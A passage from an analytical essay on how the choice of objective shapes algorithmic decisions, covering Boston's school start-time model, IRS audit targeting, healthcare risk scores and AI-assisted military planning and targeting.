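WBUR (2017) reported that the plan would change the times of 105 of the 125 schools. Some would move by two hours or more, for example from 9:30 to 7:15. Jacobs, in *Boston starts at 7:15 am, so teens can sleep in*, counts more than three dozen schools with younger pupils that would start at 7:15 or 7:30.

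### What a change of two hours cost in the model

An invented elementary school shows how much a penalty for change can matter. The school currently starts at 9:30, and all other schools' start times are fixed. The model picks the time with the lowest total.

| Start time | Bus penalty | Late-finish penalty | Hours moved | Total if change is free | Total at 2 points per hour | Total at 4 points per hour |
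|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9:30 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 8:30 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| 7:15 | 1 | 0 | 2.25 | 1 | 5.5 | 10 |

If changing the start time carries no penalty, the school moves to 7:15. With a penalty of 2 points per hour of change, it moves to 8:30. With 4 points per hour, it stays at 9:30 and its pupils still finish late.

The recommended timetable also depends on how the penalty measures change. Moving one school by two hours and moving four schools by half an hour both add up to two hours. A penalty on the number of schools moved would favour the first option, while a penalty on the square of each school's time change would favour the second. Nobody had asked Boston's parents which they preferred, though they might well have chosen the second.

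Penalising change would not have been neutral either. A school with a popular 8:30 start would have been more likely to keep it simply because it already had it, and the unfairness of the old timetable would have carried over into the new one. Leaving out the penalty, however, amounts to assuming that families can rearrange their jobs and childcare without difficulty. Whoever sets the penalty's weight must therefore decide how far families are entitled to keep the hours they have built their lives around.

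Some of the harm would have continued long after the change. *Read the letter from the NAACP condemning the new Boston Public School start times* (2017) quotes three civil rights and community groups who objected to school days ending at 1:15 or 1:55. They wrote that parents of colour were more likely to have low-paid jobs with inflexible hours, and less likely to be able to afford after-school care. The district's goal for elementary schools counted only pupils who finished after 4:00, so a finish at 1:15 counted the same as one at 3:55.

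The model's options were just as narrow. It could move a school's start time but could not recommend after-school care, although the district's presentation listed this among the needs that people had raised. It also assigned each school a single start time, so it could not propose moving a school by half an hour each year. Staff could have planned either measure separately, but they intended to put the savings into classrooms and introduce the whole timetable nine months later.

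### How far the omission explains the revolt

More than 8,000 people signed a petition against the plan, and about 80 testified against it. Their complaints closely matched what the specification had left out. Parents objected to the cost of after-school care, the effect on their working hours, and having children on up to three different schedules. On 22 December the superintendent, Tommy Chang, withdrew the plan. GBH's *Boston Public Schools reverses decision to change start times* (2017) quotes his explanation that it had "caused a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended".

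A penalty for change would probably have reduced the anger by preventing the largest shifts, but it would not have dealt with every complaint. Older students worried about after-school jobs and looking after younger siblings, which even a small change in school hours could have disrupted. CommonWealth Beacon's *School start times zero sum game* describes the underlying conflict, which is that the buses run in shifts, so later high schools meant earlier elementary schools for many families. Goodman accepts that too many families might have rejected the change however the district explained it.

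Part of the problem was how families found out, which a better set of weights would not have fixed. They had discussed general aims for more than a year but saw their own school's new hours only after the committee had voted. Citizens for Public Schools (2018), a campaign group, told the committee that during 18 months of consultation officials had never revealed the changes they were considering.

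### An unfair timetable and an incomplete measure of fairness

Joi Ito, then at MIT, at first sided with the protesters and helped with a newspaper article that blamed the city's political process. He changed his mind after meeting the researchers, as he recounts in *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI*. They showed him a photograph of the protesting parents. Nearly all of them were white, in a district where about 15% of families were white. Ito came to believe that the plan was much better for most people, and that families would have agreed if they had understood its goals. But he doubted that privileged families would voluntarily give up good start times to help poorer ones.

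Goodman also thinks the algorithm became a scapegoat. In her view, it could have produced a more acceptable, though somewhat less equitable, plan if the district had given more weight to stability. She does not put all the blame on better-off parents, because the district gave people no chance to explore the model and no process for challenging the result.

The figures on race from the old timetable support the view that the plan exposed an existing unfairness. The photograph is weaker evidence about who stood to lose, because it shows only who attended a protest, and parents with inflexible jobs may have been at work or at home with their children. Organisations that represent minority families also opposed the plan, even though they supported later start times for high schools.

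They objected partly to the definition of equity. In Lawyers for Civil Rights' *Joint Statement on Boston Public Schools' Re-evaluation of Bell Times*, two of the groups argued that a racial equity assessment must look beyond an equal distribution of start times. A 7:15 start may be a nuisance for a parent who can leave work early but cause another to lose their job. Equal shares of popular times are a proxy for equal treatment that leaves out this difference.

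The district had recognised in its equity statement that change might be especially hard for poorer families, but its survey could not show how hard. Schools with more disadvantaged pupils had lower response rates, and Bertsimas and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell whether work led families with different incomes to want different times. The claim that the plan was better for most people therefore depends on how the district measured "better", and its measures did not include the hardship these families feared.

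The public had some part in the process. The district's presentation names a working group of 22 people, including three students, two members listed as parents and the president of the teachers' union. Members of the public could help choose broad aims, but they had no chance to compare complete timetables and say which harms were too great. American kidney patients, by contrast, had objected to a specific formula while it was still a proposal.

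This second account explains why groups that wanted high schools to start later still opposed the plan, while Ito's account better explains why protests from wealthier areas were so prominent. Both can be true, because a timetable can be fairer than the old one by a useful measure and still seriously burden some of the people it is meant to help.

### San Francisco and later tools

In their 2019 paper, Bertsimas and colleagues called the protesting families' concerns legitimate and wrote that the model could include them as further objectives. They also hoped that algorithms would let leaders follow "an objective standard agreed upon by the community" instead of special interests. The Boston committee had agreed on such a standard in general terms, but agreement on the goals did not extend to the school hours that followed from them.

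Delarue and Martin took a different approach in San Francisco, where the district asked for help in December 2020. According to UVA Darden, the business school where Delarue now works, they simplified the estimate of bus costs so that the software could produce a timetable in tens of seconds, compared with 30 minutes in Boston. They narrowed the choice to a few thousand timetables that would not greatly increase the bus budget. District officials could then tick constraints in a spreadsheet and compare the best remaining options.

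INFORMS's *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025) explains that the officials could see how much each option would disrupt existing routines. The district chose three start times, 7:50, 8:40 and 9:30, and introduced them in 2021. Delarue, Lian and Martin report in *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision* (2026) that all 133 schools received new schedules and that the district saves more than $5 million a year on transport. They call this the first optimisation-driven change of school start times in the United States, which implies that Boston had not implemented its own plan by then.

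According to INFORMS, most elementary school families and staff in a later survey approved. *Surprise?* (2023), a summary of families' responses, gives an average satisfaction of 3.26 out of 5, where 3 is neutral, with averages of 3.41 among Asian families and 2.98 among African American families. Overall approval figures can therefore obscure differences between the groups whose treatment was at issue in Boston.

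The success also does not prove that the spreadsheet prevented a revolt. California law required later starts by 2022, and San Francisco's schools were teaching online when the district planned the change, so many daily routines had already been disrupted. The earliest start was 7:50, not 7:15. Officials could choose only from timetables that met the researchers' limit on bus costs.

Other districts have bought software mainly for bus routes. In Louisville, Kentucky, a district with too few drivers paid $265,000 to a company called AlphaRoute. *Don't throw technology at it* (Hurst, 2023) cites a news report that called the first day of school in August 2023 a "logistical meltdown". *AI bus route fail* (2023) reports that the district had cut its routes from 730 to 600, and argues that the choice of what to optimise usually matters more than how it is optimised. If the stops stayed the same,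 each route had about 22% more of them on average. Boston had left itself more slack by removing only 50 of the 120 buses it could have removed.

Asking the public to supply the weights also raises a technical problem. *A community-driven optimization framework for redrawing school attendance boundaries* (2025) used input from residents and officials, but lists as a limitation that its team did not fully explore the effect of weights taken from a survey. A district that adopts such weights may not know whether a slightly different survey would have moved the boundary.

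In newer work, Martin tries to discover people's preferences through conversation. Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin (2026), in *Let's Have a Conversation*, attribute the failure of Boston's plan to stakeholders' feeling that they had been excluded. Their simplified version of the San Francisco problem has ten schools and two main objectives, transport costs and disruption to families. A language model questions a user about a timetable, proposes one and revises it when the user objects.

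The researchers tested the system in nearly 3,500 conversations with simulated parents, principals and officials, each with a fixed set of preferences. It found the best timetable for the simulated person 65% of the time through conversation, and 17% after a single exchange. Each conversation served one person's preferences, but the 76 parents who had answered the survey at one large Boston elementary school disagreed about every start time on the list, with at least one liking it and at least one disliking it.

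## Tax audits and health programmes: one dataset, different definitions of success

Boston's planners had to weigh several goals against each other, but even a system with a single goal can produce very different results depending on how people measure that goal. Researchers have tested this with two American systems, one that chooses which tax returns to audit and one that chooses which patients get extra care. In both cases they kept the same data and changed the success criterion.

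Both systems rank people by a target variable that is a proxy for something else, such as a patient's need for care, which researchers call the construct. Every proxy is somewhat inaccurate, but the errors may affect all groups equally. They become unfair when the proxy is consistently too high or too low for some groups, as the five-year cap on liver benefit made it for younger patients.

### Estimating a racial gap without data on race

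The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, does not ask taxpayers for their race, so Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) had to estimate it in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*. They used about 148 million tax returns for 2014, of which the IRS had audited about 780,000.

For each return, the researchers used Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that the taxpayer was Black, based on first name, surname and neighbourhood. For example, if 12% of the population is Black, the odds start at 0.12 ÷ 0.88 = 0.136. If a taxpayer's first name is twice as common among Black people as among others, their surname is three times as common, and Black people are four times as likely as others to live in their neighbourhood, the odds rise to 0.136 × 2 × 3 × 4 = 3.27, a probability of about 77%. The method assumes that the three clues are unrelated within each racial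 group, which is probably not quite true.

The researchers then estimated the gap in audit rates in two ways. The first counts a taxpayer with a 77% probability of being Black as 0.77 of a Black taxpayer and 0.23 of a non-Black one. This mixes the two groups, so it tends to understate the gap. The second fits a straight line to the audit rate as that probability rises from 0 to 100%. It tends to overstate the gap because names and neighbourhoods also reflect income, which affects audits independently. The researchers confirmed both tendencies using North Carolina voter records, in which people had stated their own race, so the true gap should lie between the two estimates.

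By the first method, the IRS audited 1.24% of Black taxpayers and 0.43% of others, a gap of 0.81 percentage points. By the second, the gap was 1.34 points. The IRS therefore audited Black taxpayers 2.9 to 4.7 times as often as others. Results for four other years between 2010 and 2018 were similar.

### Wrongly claimed credits or total unpaid tax

Much of the gap arises among people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment to low- and middle-income workers that depends mainly on their earnings and number of children. The credit is refundable, so a person who owes less tax than the credit is worth receives the difference in cash. Black taxpayers claim it more often than others, and the IRS audits claimants more than four times as often as everyone else. Even among claimants, the IRS audited about 3.00% of Black taxpayers and 1.04% of others.

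Claimants can underpay by reporting too little income or by claiming credits they are not entitled to. According to public documents, the main audit programme for EITC claimants targets wrongly claimed credits. Its software selects returns automatically and does not use race as an input.

To test whether this criterion causes the gap, Elzayn and colleagues used nearly 72,000 audits of randomly chosen taxpayers, in which examiners checked almost every line of the return. They treated the EITC claimants in this group as the whole population and simulated different ways of choosing 1.45% of them to audit, which matches the actual audit rate.

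| Basis for choosing returns | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| IRS practice in 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Predicted wrongly claimed credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Actual wrongly claimed credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Predicted total unpaid tax | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Actual total unpaid tax | 0.74% | 1.63% |

The rows with "actual" amounts are based on perfect knowledge of every error, which no tax authority has. Changing the criterion from credits to total unpaid tax reverses the gap, with or without perfect knowledge. Audits chosen by predicted total unpaid tax also uncovered more money, an average of $10,164 each, compared with $5,952 for those chosen by predicted credit errors.

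The reversal happens because the two criteria pick up different mistakes. Credits have a maximum value ($6,143 for the EITC in 2014), and the largest credit errors usually involve a child whom the taxpayer was not entitled to claim. About 27% of Black claimants made such an error, compared with 16% of others. The rules may contribute to this, because a person who helps support an unmarried partner's child cannot claim that child, and Black Americans are less likely to be married. Hidden business income has no maximum, and some high-income claimants report so little that they appear to qualify for the credit. Most of the largest cases involve people who are not Black.

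The IRS keeps its selection rules confidential, so the simulation cannot prove how the agency's software works. But selecting returns by predicted credit errors produced a gap of 1.75 points, close to the actual 1.96. With perfect knowledge of those errors, the gap would have been only 1.08 points, so faulty predictions probably add to it. One possible reason is that birth certificates, which the IRS uses to check claims, more often lack the father's name for children claimed by Black taxpayers.

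Taxpayers can appeal against the result of an audit, but they could not have discovered this pattern from their own cases. The agency keeps the rules confidential because people who knew them could adjust their returns to avoid an audit. Outsiders can therefore study the criterion only with the agency's cooperation, which these researchers had.

### Whether tax is owed, or how much

Black, Elzayn and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity*, used the same random audits but included taxpayers of all incomes, and changed what the models predict. They compared models that predict the probability of an error above $200 with models that predict the size of the error. Each model selected 0.644% of returns for audit, the average audit rate from 2010 to 2014. The table includes a simple statistical model, similar to the one the IRS has traditionally used, and a random forest,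 which is more flexible and combines many decision trees.

| Model and what it predicts | Unpaid tax found per year | Audits finding no significant error | Cost to the IRS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model, probability | $6.07 billion | 12.8% | $0.21 billion |
| Random forest, probability | $3.05 billion | 3.5% | $0.08 billion |
| Random forest, amount | $10.22 billion | 23.3% | $0.50 billion |

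The random forest that predicted the probability of an error was the most accurate at finding errors but found the least money. It selected mostly lower-middle and middle earners and nobody from the top fifth. Although the error rate rises with income, the errors of lower-middle and middle earners were easier to predict. When the same method predicted the amount of money instead, it selected more high earners.

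Black and colleagues also tried to correct the probability model with constraints. Requiring it to catch the same share of errant taxpayers at every income level cut the tax found to $0.69 billion and still left too few audits of the highest earners. In this case, replacing the poor criterion worked far better than constraining it.

### How the budget favoured cheap audits

The results change if the budget limits spending instead of the number of audits. The IRS can check a tax credit by letter, but auditing a business often requires a skilled examiner and a meeting. In the data, audits of the highest earners could cost up to 41 times as much as the cheapest audits.

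| | Letter about a credit | Visit to a business |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an error | 95% | 40% |
| Tax owed if there is an error | $300 | $20,000 |
| Expected tax found | $285 | $8,000 |
| Cost to the agency | $20 | $800 |
| Expected tax per dollar spent | $14.25 | $10 |

The letter is more likely to find an error, but the visit has the higher expected amount. When the agency divides that amount by the cost, the letter ranks first again. For the price of one visit, the agency can send 40 letters and expect $11,400. But 40 households then have to find documents, often while the agency withholds their refunds. Black and colleagues included only the examiners' time in the cost because they had no data on the taxpayers' time.

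The researchers estimated that the IRS had spent about $125 million a year on these audits. When each model selected audits from the top of its list until that money ran out, the model that predicted the amount found $2.2 billion and the one that predicted the probability found $3.7 billion. Selecting the audits with the best return per dollar found far more, up to $21.1 billion, but almost all of those audits were of low earners.

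That return may be partly overstated, because the IRS treats a claim as wrong if the taxpayer does not answer the letter. An earlier study of EITC audits by letter, which Black and colleagues cite, found that up to 75% ended against the taxpayer because the mail was undeliverable or the reply was missing or insufficient. Some of those people may well have been entitled to the money.

Performance measures encouraged the same choice, because an agency that judges its software by how rarely an audit finds nothing will prefer to predict the probability of finding something. The federal government also lists the EITC as having a high risk of improper payments, and estimates that about a quarter are improper. The high audit rate for claimants dates from 1997, when House Republicans and the Clinton administration agreed to keep funding the credit in return for stricter enforcement. But Elzayn and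 colleagues point out that Congress does not require the IRS to put wrongly claimed credits ahead of other unpaid tax.

The researchers accept that changing the criterion would be expensive. An EITC audit costs the IRS about $370 for a return with substantial business income and $23 for one without. Returns with substantial business income would go from 3% of EITC audits to 93%, raising the average cost about tenfold, from roughly $33 to $345. The average audit would find about $4,200 more, so the change would easily pay for itself if the budget can grow.

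If the budget is fixed, the other criterion may not find more money than the credit criterion. The money for 100 audits under the credit criterion, which find about $595,000, would pay for only about ten under the other. Those ten would be the most promising, but they would have to find nearly $60,000 each to match the total. Congress sets the budget, so it also influences which criterion looks efficient.

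In 2023 the IRS announced a plan to study whether it could audit more business returns by letter, for example by asking for proof of deductions. Using letters could make these audits cheaper, but the study does not change how the software selects returns.

### Healthcare costs in place of illness

The best-known case of a misleading proxy comes from American healthcare. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines commercial software that selects patients for programmes offering extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The industry estimates that such products cover about 200 million people a year. The researchers had records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large teaching hospital. The hospital automatically put forward patients with risk scores in the top 3% for its programme and asked doctors to consider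 others above the 55th percentile.

The software predicted the cost of patients' care in the following year about equally well for Black and White patients. Among patients with the highest 5% of scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But Black patients at the threshold for automatic selection had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients with the same score. The accurate cost predictions underestimated Black patients' illness because their care cost $1,801 less per year than care for White patients with the same number of conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty, distrust and discrimination by doctors all reduce the care Black patients receive.

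The manufacturer had reasons to predict cost. The programmes were partly meant to save money, and insurers keep precise records of spending, whereas no single number measures a person's health. Cost was also the industry's standard. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used products, it judged them by how well they predicted cost, so a manufacturer that switched to predicting illness would probably have scored worse.

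Obermeyer and colleagues measured the effect in two ways. They first simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. The calculation uses patients' actual illnesses, so it shows the size of the problem but not what new software could achieve. They then trained three new models on the same hospital's data, changing only the target.

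| Target | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

The first and last models each do best by their own measure, and the differences in performance are modest, but the Black share nearly doubles from the first to the last. Someone who looked only at overall accuracy could have chosen any of the three models without noticing that change.

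Doctors did not make up for the problem. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme. The share would have been 18.3% if doctors had picked patients at random from each band of scores, and 26.9% if they had picked those with the most predicted chronic conditions.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data for about 3.7 million patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. A new target that combined health and cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

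### Whether a better target is enough

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues argue in *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023) that gaps between target and purpose are a recurring fault in systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and then make a decision about that person. They identified 47 possible examples of such systems from 387 reports, articles and web pages, and examined eight in detail. They found at least partial evidence of the same seven problems in all eight.

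One of the problems is the gap between the target, which the model predicts, and the construct, which the decision-maker cares about. Courts want to know whether a defendant will commit a crime, but the data record only arrests, which also depend on where the police patrol. Employers want good staff, but may have only sales figures, which leave out whether someone is polite to customers or helps colleagues. If the target and construct differ, accuracy in predicting the target is little evidence of accuracy in predicting the construct. Wang and colleagues add that social scientists also use proxies, but mostly to study groups, where an error about one person matters less. They conclude that such systems are "presumptively illegitimate" and that developers should have to show why a particular use is not harmful.

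The tax software has the same gap, although it falls slightly outside their definition because it predicts an error already on the return. Both cases also support the reply that people can choose a better target. Obermeyer and colleagues write that "label biases are fixable", and the manufacturer's 84% reduction is good evidence for this. The simulated tax audits found more money while removing the excess audits of Black claimants.

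Both corrections depended on better measurements than most organisations have. The tax researchers had thorough audits of random taxpayers, and the hospital researchers could link each score to diagnoses and blood tests. Without these data, nobody could have seen how far each system's target was from its purpose. The manufacturer also began correcting its product after outsiders found the fault, when the product was already in use. This supports the demand that developers justify their targets before a system is used.

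The new targets are proxies too. A count of chronic conditions misses undiagnosed ones, which may be more common among patients who receive less care. Total unpaid tax leaves out how well audits deter other people and how much they burden the person audited. A better target can therefore greatly reduce unfairness and still not fully capture what the audits or health programme are meant to achieve.

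Even with a better target, a good prediction may not lead to a good decision, which is another of the seven problems. Wang and colleagues give the example of a student who is likely to leave school because the family is moving to another city. The prediction is correct, but extra tutoring would not help. Hospitals likewise assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most from the programme, and predicting illness instead of cost does not test that assumption.

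The focus on prediction can also narrow the options considered. A risk score fits naturally with a decision to detain a defendant, so courts may give less attention to measures that help people attend their hearings.

### When several targets are defensible

Often nobody can say which target is right. Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Target Multiplicity*, propose a way to measure how much the choice matters when places are limited. They combine the predictions for several targets into one weighted sum, as Boston's timetable model did with its goals. The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1. A person's result is ambiguous if some weights would give them a place and others would not. The system's ambiguity is the share of people with ambiguous results.

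For example, a hospital has two places for five patients and scores each patient from 0 to 100 for predicted cost and predicted illness.

| Patient | Cost score | Illness score | Gets a place if cost has a weight of |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 90 | Any weight |
| B | 80 | 30 | More than 60% |
| C | 40 | 80 | Less than 50% |
| D | 60 | 60 | Between 50% and 60% |
| E | 20 | 20 | No weight |

Three of the five patients have ambiguous results, so the ambiguity is 60%. Patient D would not get a place if the hospital used either target alone, but would get one under a compromise between them.

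Allegheny County in Pennsylvania already uses such a combination to help decide who gets housing support. For each homeless person, it adds up the predicted chances of a psychiatric hospital stay, a jail booking and at least four emergency visits within a year. Using an unweighted sum is itself a choice to count the three predictions equally.

Watson-Daniels and colleagues applied their method to data released by Obermeyer and colleagues. They found that changing the target can alter more selections than switching between models that predict the same target almost equally well. A team that tests several models for only one target can therefore miss the larger source of disagreement. The method can also find the weights that give a particular group the most or the fewest places, so a hospital could see the range before choosing.

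The measure can also help someone contest a decision. The hospital can tell patient E that no weighting of its two targets would have earned a place, but it would have to defend its choice of weights to B, C or D. If most results are ambiguous, the organisation may need to discuss its aims further before it uses the software. But the measure covers only the targets that somebody has proposed. If nobody had suggested ranking patients by emergency visits, E's rejection would still look secure even if E came first in that ranking.

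## Military planning: which courses of action reach the commander

In about 1950, a team led by the mathematician Edwin Paxson at RAND, an organisation that advised the US Air Force, tried to compute the best bomber force for a war with the Soviet Union. The team compared hundreds of thousands of combinations of aircraft and bombs by the damage each could do for a given amount of money. It recommended a large fleet of cheap turboprops, but the Air Force wanted fast jets.

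Its officers, many of them pilots, objected that the study counted a lost aircraft as a cost in dollars and gave no separate weight to the crew's lives. Suppose the same budget buys either 100 slow bombers, of which the enemy shoots down 40, or 60 fast ones, of which it shoots down nine. If every surviving bomber destroys one target, the slow fleet destroys 60 targets and the fast fleet 51. With eight people in each crew, the slow fleet also loses 320 airmen instead of 72, or about 28 more for each extra target. A ranking by damage per dollar would correctly put the slow fleet first, but it would not show how many more airmen that fleet loses.

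Charles Hitch, who headed RAND's economics department, argued in 1953 that analysts can rarely measure a nation's ultimate aims, so they solve a smaller problem with a criterion of its own. If that criterion conflicts with the larger aim, Hitch warned, they are solving the wrong problem, and even a precise result may be worse than useless to the client. In one of his examples, analysts had favoured large wartime convoys because they improved the ratio of submarines sunk to merchant ships lost. But large convoys take longer to assemble and crowd the ports when they arrive, so the same ships deliver less cargo.

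In a later RAND study from the 1950s, which the Nautilus Institute put online in 2012, Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues widened the question to include the bombers' bases and how far each was from the places an enemy could attack it from. Wohlstetter (1958) wrote in *Systems Analysis Versus Systems Design* that a good analysis starts and ends with the Air Force's objectives but may refine them along the way. Yet in another RAND paper, *Strategic bombing and the thermonuclear breakthrough*, Lewis (1981) argued that the goals of bombing had become disconnected from traditional national military aims. Lewis thought that an early atomic attack would probably not have knocked the Soviet Union out of a major war. A bomber force could therefore rate highly on the destruction it could cause and still not achieve what the government wanted from it.

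### How a staff arrives at its options

Officers call a plan under consideration a course of action. In the American joint planning process, the staff analyse the mission, develop several courses of action, wargame each one by playing it through against an imagined opponent, compare them and recommend one. The commander can approve, change or reject it.

People settle much of the specification before anyone drafts an option. The president and the defence secretary set the political aim, and the commander turns it into an end state, meaning the conditions that should hold when the operation ends. The staff list what their orders require and forbid, and lawyers advise on the law of war. A course of action should achieve the mission with the forces and time available, carry an acceptable risk, and differ enough from the other options to give the commander a choice.

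Staffs often compare the remaining options in a table. Suppose a headquarters has orders to protect merchant ships near a strait, and its staff score three options out of ten on each criterion, where ten is best.

| Option | Quick effect | Safety of own forces | Safety of civilians | Total, equal weights | Total if quick effect counts three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escort the ships | 6 | 5 | 9 | 20 | 32 |
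| Strike the launch sites | 8 | 7 | 3 | 18 | 34 |
| Send the ships by another route | 4 | 9 | 10 | 23 | 31 |

With equal weights, the other route ranks first. Shipping companies and transport ministries decide where merchant ships sail, so a staff that lists only what its own forces can do may omit that route (the third row). Escorts then rank first with a score of 20. A commander can see and dispute the weights, but would have to think of the missing route unprompted.

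The option of doing nothing rarely reaches the commander. It usually fails the first test, which is that a course of action must achieve the mission, because whoever set the mission has already decided that something must happen. Under American doctrine, planners should still consider diplomatic and economic measures to deter an opponent, although other departments would have to carry out most of them.

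Human staffs can also limit the options on purpose. Henry Kissinger, a former US secretary of state, joked in his memoirs that officials would offer a policymaker nuclear war, present policy or surrender, leaving present policy as the only real choice.

### Ten plans in eight seconds

AI tools now draft courses of action, simulate how they might unfold and rank targets. In the US Air Force's DASH 2 experiment in 2025, human staff and AI tools had to plan an attack on a list of targets using the aircraft and weapons available. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while the tools produced ten in about eight seconds. The tools were therefore about 400 times faster per plan, but not all of the tools' plans would have worked.

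The US defence department, which now calls itself the Department of War, reported that the software was about as accurate as people after only two weeks of development. In one case, a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%.

DASH 3 covered a wider range of problems. Indian Defense News' *U.S. Air Force Reveals AI Outperformed Human Planners* (2026) describes planners from the United States, Canada and Britain and tools from six developers working on airstrikes, rerouting aircraft after damage to a base, investigating unusual signals and defending a disabled ship. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, people typically took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their options were viable and tactically valid. The AI tools took less than a minute, and the best of them reached 97%.

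This comparison somewhat favors the software because it sets the best of several tools against typical human performance, but a gap of 49 percentage points is still large. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the Air Force team behind the experiments, also said his team had seen no hallucinations (facts invented by the software).

The experiments are good evidence that software can quickly find workable answers to a problem somebody else has set. In DASH 2, the problem included the targets and the weapons, so leaving a target alone was not an option. The task in DASH 3, investigating a signal, allowed for responses other than force. Ohlund said the DASH 3 tools took into account risk, fuel, time, the mix of forces and routes. Risk may include harm to civilians, but only if somebody has supplied an estimate of it. A plan is viable if forces could carry it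 out, but that doesn't mean they should.

In DASH 2, two vendors each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. At that speed, software rather than people would have to rank the plans, because a commander cannot read 300 of them. The software's success criterion would then determine which few a person sees.

The top score also becomes less reliable as the list grows, for the same reason that the portfolio method favoured assets with large estimation errors. Suppose all the plans are equally good, and the estimates of their value have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 10 points. On average, the highest-scoring of three plans will be overrated by about 8.5 points, and the highest-scoring of 300 by nearly 29. A list of 300 ways to escort ships or strike launch sites would also still leave out the option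 of sending the ships by another route.

### Simulated wargames and new targets

The Pentagon also wants AI to help plan whole campaigns. In March 2025 its Defense Innovation Unit, which brings in commercial technology, announced a planning project called Thunderforge. According to DefenseScoop (2025), Scale AI won the prototype contract and would combine its own software with Anduril's and a language model from Microsoft. The US commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe were to receive the system first. Defense One (2025) lists the intended uses as developing campaigns, allocating resources across a theatre and making strategic assessments.

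The contract announcement, which MeriTalk quotes, describes AI agents that simulate wargames and "refine proposed courses of action". Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (June 2025) reported that the Indo-Pacific command was about to use the tools in an annual exercise in which its staff face a simulated enemy.

When a planning system refines a proposed course of action, the commander and the politicians above still set the end state. But if the system uses a simulation, somebody also has to decide how the simulated enemy reacts, when the simulation ends and what counts as winning. If it ends after 30 days, a blockade that would bring the enemy to negotiate on day 40 looks like a failure. Diplomats can affect the result only if somebody has included moves for them. The contractor, the command's staff or both could make these choices, and a commander who sees only the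 results would find it hard to tell which assumptions produced them.

The range of options is even narrower in a tool that suggests only targets. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) reported on such software in June, along with concerns about how the military would govern software agents. If the tool lists only targets, a commander can choose a different one or reject them all, but someone else has to make the case for pausing the strikes.

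### Maven and the measure of success

The Maven Smart System, the best-known American system, has already been used in war. According to Lawfare, it grew out of Project Maven, which the US military began in 2017. Palantir, a data-analysis company, makes the software. NATO bought a version in 2025 for the command that runs its operations.

*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes Maven as a program that combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence. Maven can suggest targets and help staff compare ways of striking them, while language models such as Anthropic's Claude summarise documents. Senior US officials said the Pentagon used Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons in the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026 (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*).

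Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said that targeting a thousand sites took 50 to 100 analysts six months in 2003, and that one person did the equivalent in two weeks in 2026, according to Rudaw. That would cut the labour by a factor of 650 to 1,300. The figure comes from the vendor, and it measures how much faster people can prepare targets, so it is little evidence of how well they check them.

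Several groups set the limits within which Maven ranks targets. Political leaders decided to go to war and wanted an overwhelming opening attack. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, kept the list of sites identified in advance, which military lawyers could review. The command also had a small team to reduce civilian harm. Palantir built the software that turned candidate targets into recommendations. The nearest equivalent of "do nothing" for any one site was to leave it off the list.

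The measure of success may have been the weakest part of the planning. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), former US official Steven Feldstein says the military mainly uses these systems to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible. US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and about 13,000 in the first month. Almost nine months later, Iran was still attacking US forces in the region and few oil tankers were passing through the Strait of Hormuz. Feldstein thinks leaders have "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

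Hitch could have made the same criticism of a ratio of submarines to ships. *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* (Arquilla, 2026) also argues that strategic air power failed against Iran even with the help of AI. That failure does not show that Maven worked badly. Former officials told O'Connor that the systems largely did what people had programmed them to do. A government with no such software could have made the same strategic mistake, but no one could have detected the mistake from a count of targets struck.

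### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A United Nations fact-finding mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). At least 123 of the dead were children, according to *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026), which summarises a Bloomberg investigation.

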